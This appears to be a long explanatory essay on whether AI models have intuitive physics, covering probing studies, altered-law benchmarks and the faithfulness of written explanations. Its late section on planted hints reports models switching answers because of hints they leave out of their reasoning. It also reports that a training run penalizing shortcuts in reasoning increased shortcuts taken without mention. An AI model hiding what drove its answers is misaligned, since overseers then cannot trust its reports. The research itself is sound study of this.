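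Flipping a coin for each video would get 25% of the pairs right, while a model that always gives the same answer would get none. VideoLLaMA3's low score therefore suggests a strong tendency to give the same answer, which could hide whatever it can detect in the videos. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 660 other pairs, using solutions that state what is visible before explaining and judging it. Its score rose to 41.7%. Part of this large gain from so few examples probably came from the model no longer giving the same answer so often.

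### A video model that doesn't use words

If the language part is the problem, a model without one should do better. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) seemed to show this in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They tested V-JEPA, a model that learns from ordinary videos by predicting abstract features of hidden parts rather than the missing pixels. These features are numbers that a second network computes from the hidden parts, and they can leave out details such as the exact texture of a carpet.

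To test V-JEPA, the researchers had it predict the features of upcoming frames and measured how far its predictions were from the actual features. As with PLATO, they treated a large prediction error as surprise. In each pair of videos, they counted the one with the larger error as V-JEPA's choice of the impossible video. It was right 98% of the time on IntPhys (the predecessor of IntPhys 2), 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70% on every property tested in IntPhys.

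Two text-generating models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, saw both videos and had to say which was impossible. They did only slightly better than untrained networks. The untrained networks scored between 54% and 58% on the five GRASP properties where V-JEPA clearly beat them, so even a score in the high fifties can come from superficial differences between the videos. But on GRASP, V-JEPA was no better than the untrained networks at judging collisions or whether solid objects can pass through each other.

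V-JEPA's lead over text-generating models nearly disappeared on IntPhys 2, a harder test than IntPhys. A version that scored 98.3% on IntPhys scored 53.8% on IntPhys 2, the same as GPT-4o. The newer V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5%, two points above Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In *Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data*, researchers trained V-JEPA on SAYCam, a collection of videos that capture part of what a child sees. They used 0.01% of the usual amount of video, but the model did about as well on IntPhys 2 as the fully trained V-JEPA. They concluded that neither more video nor more childlike video is enough for current designs. But the fully trained V-JEPA scores close to chance on IntPhys 2, so matching it isn't difficult, and the result reveals little about what V-JEPA learned from the extra data.

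Other critics asked whether V-JEPA's prediction error measures physical surprise. An object that suddenly jumps across the screen is physically impossible, but its motion is also unusual, and that alone could raise the model's error. In *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) mirrored the videos from GRASP and IntPhys, turned them upside down or played them backwards. All three changes preserve the general statistics of the motion. A mirrored video is still physically possible, but an upside-down or reversed one usually isn't if it involves gravity or momentum.

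On GRASP, V-JEPA's error correctly rose for upside-down and reversed videos but not for mirrored ones. On IntPhys, where V-JEPA had scored 98%, its error rose only for the mirrored videos.

In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 even more directly. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is physically possible only above the platform, and continuing to fall only above the opening. V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform to stop it.

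They then chose a single cut-off and counted any error above it as "impossible". This cut-off classified 80.7% of the videos correctly when there was an opening and 27.1% when there was a platform, averaging 53.9%. If they had tested only the opening, the model would have seemed to understand support quite well. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) describes the same problem in a pair of IntPhys videos. Three models had a larger error for the possible event, perhaps because only that video contained much motion.

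Hristov and colleagues also trained linear probes on V-JEPA 2's features, and the probes were 57.9% accurate on IntPhys 2 videos from new scenes. This modest result suggests that the features contain some information about what is physically possible, even though the model's prediction error is an unreliable guide to it. A gap between what a model's features contain and what its predictions show can therefore occur without any use of words, so a poor connection between vision and language can't fully explain such gaps.

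### The answer depends on the probe

The gap is clearer in video generators, because they often produce impossible motion. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, looked for physical information inside three of them. These models create a video by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The researchers ran this process backwards on existing videos to find out how a model would represent them, and trained linear probes on the model's activity along the way.

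Probes on a video generator called WAN distinguished possible from impossible videos with 81.27% accuracy, averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71.36% for V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video that WAN takes as input were at chance. So WAN did more than pass along information that was already easy to read from its input, which may be all that happened with the block towers.

Another study from the same month, *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026), ranks such models differently. It compared linear probes with more powerful ones that can follow how a model's activity changes during a video. It counted an IntPhys 2 scene as correct only if both possible videos got higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Random scores would achieve this in one scene in six (17%).

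| Model | Linear probe (% of scenes) | Most powerful probe (% of scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video, a video generator | 49.7 | 48.4 |
| V-JEPA 2, which predicts features | 38.6 | 66.0 |
| VideoMAE, which fills in hidden pixels | 31.4 | 73.9 |

The generator comes first and VideoMAE last with the linear probe, but the order is exactly reversed with the most powerful probe. Although some of these numbers are unstable (V-JEPA 2's 66.0% varied by about 12 points between training runs), the ranking clearly depends on the choice of probe.

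Ballout and colleagues averaged each text-generating model's activity over the whole video before training their probes, which mixes together what came earlier and later. The order of events matters a great deal in IntPhys 2, so the probes' chance-level results don't prove that the models had no useful information.

### Readable does not mean used

Even a very successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. For example, a picture's offset may remain inside a model as a by-product of processing shapes and colours, while the model bases its answer on something else.

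Testing whether a model uses the information it holds requires changing something inside the model. Esmati and colleagues added noise to each of WAN's 30 blocks of layers in turn while it generated videos, then used their probes to judge how much less plausible the videos became. Assuming those judgments are stable, the damage was greatest for the first nine blocks, whereas possible and impossible videos were easiest to tell apart at block 22. The block where researchers can best read the information is evidently not where the model's output depends on it most. But noise in an early block disturbs everything after it, so this doesn't show that the early blocks compute the physics. The researchers say their results don't establish that the model represents physical laws.

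For the block towers, a more specific test would change only the part of the model's activity from which the probe reads the offset. Suppose the picture shows a stable tower, but the activity is changed to represent the top block as far off-centre. A model that uses the offset should then answer that the tower will fall. If its answer stays the same, it was probably relying on something else.

Good predictions don't settle the matter either. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model of the same general type as a language model on simulated planetary orbits. It learned to predict the planets' next positions very accurately. Newton's law explains such orbits by a force that is proportional to the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them:

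F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

To see whether the model had learned anything like this, they trained it further to give the force on a planet. They then used a program to find the formula that best fitted its answers. The formula didn't resemble Newton's law, and it changed depending on which simulated solar systems they used.

The model could predict orbits without the law because an orbit is a regular curve, and its earlier points are enough to work out how it continues. A probe might well find a planet's position and speed inside such a model, since both help to continue the curve. The model might even use this information, but a planet's position and speed don't explain why its path curves.

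## Can models reason when the laws of a scene are changed?

Researchers can also test whether a model that predicts well has learned the underlying law, without examining its internals, by changing the law and checking whether the model's answers change with it. In the sliding-block scene, a model could correctly predict that red stops when it hits green just by repeating a textbook sentence. Suppose the simulator's rule is changed so that red keeps its full 2 m/s after the collision. A model that is given a few such collisions and reasons from them should predict that red will keep going, while a model that repeats familiar sentences will still predict that red stops.

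To answer correctly, the model has to notice that something is unusual, work out the new rule and apply it to a new case. Researchers can test the last step alone by stating the new law. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) grades such answers from 0 to 3. An answer earns 3 points for applying the new law and explaining the outcome with it, 2 for trying but making a serious error, 1 for mentioning the new law but explaining the outcome with real-world physics, and 0 for refusing or calling the premise impossible. A 1-point answer can still be fluent and correct about the real world.

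Leading models still have trouble when the change is stated in words. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 on open-ended "what if" questions, the highest of six models. Those questions cover far more than physics, though, and the models did better on the scientific and technical ones.

### Videos of impossible collisions

Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *InPhyRe Discovers*, tested whether vision-language models can work out an altered law from examples. They simulated colliding cubes, cylinders and spheres in PyBullet, a physics simulator. After each collision, the researchers replaced the simulator's result with their own values for the objects' speed, direction or spin, and they turned the resulting paths into videos. They made about 2,000 videos for each of seven unusual scenarios. In one scenario, a moving object keeps its full speed after hitting a resting object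 of equal mass, and in another, only red objects do this.

For each question, the model first saw three example videos from the same scenario, each with a question and the correct answer, but the prompt did not state the law. The model then received the first frame of a new video, a description of the coming collision and four possible answers, such as that an object's speed would increase, decrease or stay the same.

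The researchers tested 13 open models with roughly 1 to 25 billion parameters. Here are the results for five of them on the scenario in which the moving object keeps its speed, and on the ordinary version of the same collision.

| Model | Ordinary law, no examples (%) | Ordinary law, examples with answers (%) | Altered law, examples with answers (%) | Altered law, example videos only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
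| Qwen2-VL 7B | 67.2 | 97.6 | 94.6 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 75.9 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 3.0 |
| InternVL3 8B | 61.7 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.9 | 87.7 | 62.4 | 9.9 |
| InternVL3 2B | 77.7 | 88.4 | 18.0 | 6.1 |

When the examples include answers, three of these models seem to have learned the altered law almost perfectly, but a model can also answer correctly by copying from the examples. The questions within a scenario are all about the same kind of change, so the right answer means much the same thing every time, even though the researchers varied the wording and shuffled the options.

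To test whether the models used the videos, Sreekumar and Boddeti replaced the example videos with frames from randomly chosen videos but kept the questions and answers. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 86.8% of the combinations of model and scenario, so the models were evidently relying on the text.

When the researchers instead kept the videos and removed the questions and answers, most scores fell sharply. Qwen2-VL scored 3.8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have been strongly biased toward a particular wrong answer, most likely the one that ordinary physics gives. However, the examples had a random letter in place of each answer to show the answer format, which may have led some models to answer incorrectly.

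The models may also have been too poor at following videos to learn a law from them. In another test, the researchers showed them the whole test video, including the outcome, so they didn't need to know any law. Average accuracy rose by about one point in one scenario and fell in the other six, by as much as 16 points. *PhysEditWorld* (2026) found a similar weakness in Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model. It had to judge from gameplay clips whether gravity was low, normal or high, and its accuracy was 24.7%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Fine-tuning raised this to 95.3%, so the clips contained enough information to judge the gravity.

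Results on two InPhyRe scenarios are easy to misread. In one, objects start to spin after a head-on collision, which breaks the conservation of angular momentum. Many models did very well on it, which may be because of a mistake about ordinary physics, since several wrote incorrectly that ordinary head-on collisions make objects spin. In the other, a large, light object bounces off a small and much heavier one. This follows ordinary physics, so an altered law can't explain why Qwen2-VL got only 15.1% right, even when the examples included answers.

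When the researchers also stated the law in the examples, ten of the 13 models scored above 99% on the scenario in which the moving object keeps its speed. But in the scenario where only red objects keep their speed, nine scored below 10%. One of these, Qwen2-VL, had scored 97.5% without the statement, probably by copying answers rather than following a rule about red objects.

Models from OpenAI and Google, given two examples instead of three, also struggled. GPT-4.1 Mini fell from 74.1% on the ordinary collision to 5.1% on the altered one, and Gemini 2 Flash fell from 92.3% to 70.8%. Both models are now old. A newer benchmark, *InfiniteWorld* (2026), pairs questions with simulated videos of normal and altered gravity, friction and bounce. *InfiniteWorld* points out that earlier tests changed the question, the answer or the format along with the physics, which makes it harder to tell what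 caused a drop in accuracy.

### Three worlds described in words

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, described three worlds in everyday language to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the models received their evidence as text, errors in visual perception can't explain a failure.

In the simplest world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration. In suitable units, a push of 4 moves a block of mass 2 at a steady speed of 2, and the block stops as soon as the push ends. Red could slide into green only if somebody pushed it the whole way.

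The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because its natural place is above. Zhang invented the third, Decay World, where every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% a second. A spring that swings 10 cm to each side will swing only 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, even without friction.

Each trial had four stages:

1. Induction: the model reads 10 to 12 observations and proposes rules that explain them all.
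2. Formulation: it rewrites its rules so that someone else could apply them.
3. Prediction: it uses the rewritten rules to predict what will happen in new situations.
4. Review: it looks back over its work and says which step, if any, contains an error.

Each stage used a fresh session. The model received only the text it had written earlier, without the reasoning behind it. Zhang ran five trials per model in each world.

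| World | Model | Passed induction (of 5) | Passed formulation (of 5) | Passed prediction (of 5) | Passed all three (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| F = mv | GPT-5.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| F = mv | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Aristotle | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Aristotle | GPT-5.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Aristotle | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
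| Decay World | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Decay World | GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Decay World | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Zhang reports only six full passes in 15 trials in the F = mv world, because the rules also had to form a compact, well-organised set. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five of its trials but failed that requirement in three. Claude failed in this world because it dropped or distorted a correct rule while rewriting it.

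Zhang concludes that Gemini reverted to ordinary mechanics in the four trials where it failed induction. But its predictions passed in three of those four, which would be surprising if it were using F = ma. The strict grading may explain some of these failures. A response failed if it contained a forbidden word such as "velocity" or "friction", even in a sentence denying that the concept applied. In the Aristotelian world, Zhang penalized Claude for calling some objects "denser", because density was a forbidden concept.

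Reasoning from evidence is also harder to test in Aristotle's world, because the models have read about Aristotle. Zhang treats this prior knowledge as an obstacle for the models, since textbooks mostly present Aristotle's mechanics as a mistake. But a model that recognises the theory can also recall its rules instead of working them out, which might have helped GPT-5.5.

Decay World has no such textbook, and no trial passed all three stages. In induction, the models most often failed to infer that springs, cooling cups, spinning tops and orbits all decline at the same rate. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were correct. The other 23 had the wrong size but the right direction, which is easy to predict in a world where everything shrinks.

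When the models got the size wrong, they most often assumed that energy declined by 1% a second, though no observation mentioned energy. A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so on that assumption the 10 cm swing would still be about 6 cm after 100 seconds. The models had read evidence that contradicted the familiar relation, and sometimes had written down the right rule, but they still calculated with the familiar one. But Zhang left the rest of ordinary mechanics in place, so it may not always have been clear which ordinary formulas still applied.

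The models were also poor at finding their own mistakes. In 22 of the 30 trials with an error in the first three stages, the model's review reported no error.

### Finding the law by experiment

In newer tests, models have to collect the evidence themselves. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 simulated worlds of moving particles, with features such as invisible particles or forces that change over time. The researchers told each model that the laws might be unfamiliar. The model placed test particles, saw slightly noisy records of their paths, and then submitted a written explanation and a program that predicted new paths. To pass, it needed accurate predictions and a nearly complete explanation, which another language model graded using an expert's notes.

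Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50.0% at least once in five attempts. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.5 were 21.7% and 36.4%. GPT-5.5's predictions were the most accurate of the 11 models tested, but its explanations averaged only 0.59 out of 1. When Wiemann and colleagues allowed it more rounds of experiments, its predictions kept improving, but its explanations didn't improve noticeably after the fourth round. It had apparently settled on a formula early and kept adjusting the numbers in it.

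Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, tested models from late 2026 without warning them that a law might be altered. Their system, LongChang, lets a model push, throw and hold objects in a simulated room with balls and boxes, and build its own measuring devices. The instructions only tell it to explore freely and report what it learns. Fourteen rooms have one altered law each, and one room is normal.

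In one room, a hidden force drives the red ball north, but any push or throw switches the force off for a while. GPT-6-Astra was holding the blue ball when it saw the red one start moving. It postponed its planned test, measured the delay and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and continued with its plan.

In altered rooms, GPT-6-Astra found the law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its runs, while the other 11 models never did both. The gap is smaller for identifying the law alone, which GPT-6-Astra did in 19.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 16.7%. None of Claude's reports passed the separate check that its experiments justified every claim. Claude explored for more than twice as long on average, so it may have made more claims that could fail this check. The grader, GPT-6.1-Sol, also comes from the same company as GPT-6-Astra, which could have biased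 the results.

Noticing that something is odd is only part of the difficulty. When the researchers told GPT-6-Astra to look for altered laws and gave it a clue about each room, its success rate rose only to 28.6%. Models also reported altered laws where there were none, which is as much a failure to reason from evidence as missing a real one. In the normal room, the grader rejected 36.1% of the reports for claiming an altered law or giving an unsupported explanation. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, concluded that a decorative grey tile was slippery because a ball had travelled further on it, but the ball had already been moving before each push.

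### Would people do any better?

People's physical intuitions are also adapted to ordinary conditions. Kozhevnikov and Hegarty's study of impetus showed that knowing a different rule doesn't always change what people expect. Someone who catches balls easily might keep missing them in a room where heavy balls fall slowly. So a model that fails under altered laws could still have good intuitive physics for the ordinary world.

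That is a fair objection to treating these tests as measures of intuitive physics, but they do measure whether a model changes its answer when the evidence calls for it. A model fails at this if it keeps predicting the ordinary outcome after seeing three collisions end differently, however good its predictions are in ordinary scenes.

People also coped well with simple changes. For most scenarios, Sreekumar and Boddeti gave ten people a single example video, without a question or an answer. In many scenarios, at least nine of the ten then answered a new question correctly. They had more trouble when only red objects broke the rules, even with four examples, and many said they didn't have enough information. The comparison is rough because only ten people answered one question each per scenario. Zhang's worlds and LongChang have no human comparison, and most people would probably find them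 very hard.

If only the evidence changed and a model answered the same question correctly under both the ordinary and the altered law, it couldn't be repeating one familiar sentence. It might still be copying answers from the examples, as in InPhyRe, or recalling a less familiar formula. One of the forces in DiscoverPhysics is the Yukawa force, which physicists have long used to describe atomic nuclei. Success also wouldn't show that the model has intuitive physics. GPT-6-Astra averaged 39 turns of experiments and notes per room, which is more like laboratory work than the quick judgment a person makes when stepping out of the way of a ball.

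These studies also leave open whether training on simulated scenes helps. Sreekumar and Boddeti fine-tuned their smallest model, but on the altered scenes themselves. In the best of 12 training runs, its accuracy on the scenario in which the moving object keeps its speed rose from 48.2% to 75.0%. This shows that the model can learn a new rule from many examples, but leaves open whether it can infer one from three. A more useful experiment would train a model on ordinary collisions, then show it a few altered ones. If it adapted less well than before the training, the simulated scenes would have strengthened its habit of applying the ordinary laws instead of teaching it to reason from the examples.

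## When does a written explanation show that a model reasoned?

In DiscoverPhysics, GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but its explanations were often incomplete. The mismatch can also go the other way, when a model gives a good explanation for an answer that it reached by some other route. An explanation can be good in three different senses:

- It is true if the scene really worked that way.
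- It is plausible if it sounds right to a reader.
- It is faithful if it reports what actually produced the model's answer.

Suppose a model has learned to predict that the green block will touch the blue block whenever the gap between them is under a metre. In the usual scene, where the gap is 0.8 m, it answers "yes" and writes, "Red knocked green forward, and friction didn't stop green before it got to blue." This explanation is true, and most readers would find it plausible, but it isn't faithful because the model never used the friction coefficient. "The gap is under a metre" would have been faithful, but it poorly explains why the blocks touched.

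A false explanation can also be at least partly faithful. Qwen2.5-VL's misleading descriptions of rolling balls evidently influenced its answers, because the model was far more accurate without them.

An explanation shows how a model reasoned only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the answer. Faithfulness is harder to check than truth. Anyone with access to the scene can check whether an explanation is true, but nobody can tell from the text alone what produced the answer.

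### Explanations that persuade readers

Plausible explanations can lead people to trust wrong answers. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language model that answered "noon" when the right answer was "afternoon". Its explanation mentioned a clock on a building and shadows that suggested the sun was at its peak. This sounds convincing to someone who can't see the photo, but the explanation doesn't give the time on the clock.

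The researchers asked people to judge, without seeing the image, whether a model's answer was right. When people saw a quality score beside each explanation, their accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points, and their rate of believing wrong answers fell by 15.4 points. The score is the product of two numbers. For the first, a language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image, and a vision-language model answers them. The second is an estimate of how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer over the alternatives. The "noon" explanation got 0.50 and 0.57, for a score of about 0.29.

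For a simulated scene, researchers could answer many of these questions from the simulation trace, which would avoid a second model's mistakes. But an explanation could get a perfect score and still be unfaithful. The sentence about friction would score well on both checks, even though the model that wrote it had used only the gap.

### Matching an explanation to a causal graph

*Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checks whether explanations include the right causes as well as the right details. Its benchmark, CausalPhys, is one of the question sets used to test PhysEvolve. It has 3,062 questions about images and videos, and for each one, experts drew a graph of the causes. The points in the graph are objects, attributes such as speed, and events such as collisions. Each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect.

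A language model then compares each tested model's written reasoning with the graph. The entity score is the share of the graph's points that the reasoning mentions, and the relation score is the share of the graph's arrows that it mentions. The description score is the share of attributes and events that the reasoning describes correctly.

A graph for the sliding blocks might have six arrows. Red's motion leads to the collision, the collision gives green its speed, and green's speed and friction determine how far green can slide. That distance and the gap between green and blue determine whether they touch. The explanation "Red hit green, which slid into blue" would probably get credit for two or three of the six arrows.

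| Model | Correct answers (%) | Entities (%) | Relations (%) | Descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 78B | 59.2 | 69.7 | 30.5 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 68.0 | 27.6 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.3 | 66.0 | 24.4 | 43.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 27.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 50.7 | 58.7 | 20.0 | 33.1 |
| Llama 11B | 34.5 | 58.6 | 20.5 | 30.7 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't show what the best models of late 2026 would score. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the objects in a scene but fail to connect them into a causal account. The low relation scores fit that conclusion, but they may also reflect how much the models wrote down. People leave out causes that seem obvious, as ESPRIT's workers did, and the comparison includes no human-written explanations. The relation score is also a poor guide to whether the answers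 are right. Qwen2-VL and Llama have almost the same relation score, but Qwen2-VL's accuracy was 16 percentage points higher.

Tang and colleagues then trained Qwen2-VL 7B on 90% of the questions and tested it on the rest. One version learned from the answers alone, and another from ordinary written reasoning followed by the answer. A third learned from causal rationales, which are explanations that a larger model such as GPT-4o wrote from the experts' graphs.

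| Training | Correct answers (%) | Entities (%) | Relations (%) | Descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 | 29.1 |
| Answers only | 67.6 | 32.5 | 9.1 | 26.5 |
| Ordinary written reasoning | 65.7 | 42.8 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Causal rationales | 70.7 | 59.7 | 25.5 | 34.9 |

Training on causal rationales raised accuracy by 17.2 points, but training on answers alone raised it by 14.1. The difference is about nine of some 306 questions, which could easily be chance. The relation score rose by only 4.2 points, even though the rationales explicitly named the graph nodes and arrows used for scoring.

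The version trained only on answers became much more accurate, while its relation score fell by more than half. The score may have fallen just because the model wrote less after this training. Either way, improvements in its written reasoning can't explain the gain in accuracy.

The version trained on causal rationales also scored 62.3% on PhysBench without further training, against 58.3% for the untrained model. The comparison leaves out the version trained on answers alone, so it doesn't show whether the rationales caused the improvement.

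Tang and colleagues call their entity score "Entity Faithfulness", but it measures how closely an explanation matches the experts' graph, not how closely it matches whatever produced the model's answer. A model could pick an answer by a shortcut, write out the textbook causes and still get a full score. A high score therefore shows that an explanation is true, but not that it is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

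### Defining a concept and using it

A model can also state a rule correctly and then fail to follow it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) name this pattern after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme.

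"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly, so asking for the definition is enough to reveal the mistake. If a model's mistakes don't follow these human patterns, a correct definition is much weaker evidence of what else it can do.

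In the paper's test, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. The models then had to judge whether something was an example of the concept, write an example, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the writing tasks, 40% of the editing tasks and about 27.5% of the judging tasks. The paper reports the judging figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

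*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger. But the post halves all three rates, although Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the first. Its stronger objections are that the study had no human comparison and that students can memorise a definition without being able to use it. Similarly, people who knew Newtonian principles still had impetus-like expectations.

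Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge it in a separate session. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its earlier answers about 32% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering, the figure was 2% or less. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks for concepts it had defined correctly.

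Those concepts had nothing to do with physics, and all of these models are now old. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) provides newer evidence from physical science by pairing ordinary problems with altered versions in which the usual method no longer applies. When they had solved the ordinary version, the weakest model failed the altered one 36% of the time and the strongest failed 3% of the time. The gap between knowing a method and knowing when to use it had narrowed a great deal but hadn't closed. In one case, a model correctly labelled a quantity as an average over a layer but then used it as though it were a flow at the surface, so someone who read only the label would have thought the model had understood the problem.

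### Planting a hint

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need to know something about what produced the answer. They can plant an influence and check whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these cues systematically changed the models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning.

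With the sliding blocks, a researcher could set the gap to 1.2 m, so that green stops 20 cm short of blue, and add the sentence "A physics professor thinks that green touches blue." Suppose the added sentence changes the model's answer from "no" to "yes", and the model explains that friction was too weak to stop green. The explanation leaves out the professor's opinion, which caused the change.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied this method, with six kinds of hint, to models that write long reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

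Young tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 open models, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. A case counted only if the model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added. The five kinds of hint that add text to the question produced 10,276 such cases. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the written reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

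These rates depend heavily on how researchers run and score the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Scoring the same texts with a different method, one that began with a keyword search, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

Acknowledgement also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. Some of the earlier-conversation hints may have had no influence, because a model can switch answers for no clear reason and happen to choose the hinted one. When Young moved the wrong answer to first place in the list and added no text, models switched to it 186 times. If as many of the 650 cases with the earlier-conversation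 hint were coincidences, the models acknowledged about half of the hints that influenced them.

Someone who read only the final answers would have missed many influences that were plain in the written reasoning. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Some final answers probably had little room to acknowledge the hint, since the prompt asked the model to select one option.

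Training can make written reasoning less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes work in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points, while accuracy held steady. Sim2Reason also rewarded only correct answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which penalizing shortcuts in written reasoning raised the share of shortcuts taken without mention from 11.2% to 36.4%.

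Other training may help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports an experiment that rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their output. Afterwards, the reasoning and the output agreed more often.

Hints can show that an explanation is unfaithful but not that it is faithful, because a model might mention the professor in the hint and still invent the rest of its reasoning. If a model ignores every hint, this method can't test whether its explanations are faithful.

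### Can a reader predict the model's next answer?

Simulatability is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to changed questions, and measuring it requires no planted hints. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase test. First, the reader sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and predicts the model's answer to the changed version. Then the reader also sees the model's explanation and predicts again. The reader can be a person or another language model. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

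ESPRIT tested what a text reveals about a scene by having readers match the text to a picture. Simulatability instead tests whether the text helps readers predict the model's answers. If the friction coefficient is raised from 0.2 to 0.3, the model that looks only at the gap will still answer "yes", but a reader who believes its sentence about friction will predict "no". A reader who sees "The gap is under a metre" will predict the answer correctly, even though that explanation is a worse account of the physics.

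Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions. Most of the questions described a person and asked for a judgment, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five language models served as readers. The researchers calculated the share of the readers' errors that the explanations removed:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

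If the readers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9/30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger. The models therefore seem to have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

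By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two Qwen models did not help five readers. After training to explain themselves better, the models helped the weaker readers but misled the stronger ones, because their explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. The paper suggests that the two studies may disagree because they used different tasks. Mayne and colleagues' questions weren't about moving objects, so the gains they found may not carry over to physical scenes either.

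If a model usually answers physics questions correctly, a reader who knows the stopping-distance formula can predict its answers by solving the problems, and may not need the explanation. The scenes the model gets wrong are therefore the most revealing. The changed question also has to stay close to the original, as Mayne and colleagues point out. If the floor became ice, a reader would have to guess what friction coefficient the model assigns to ice, and the explanation wouldn't help.

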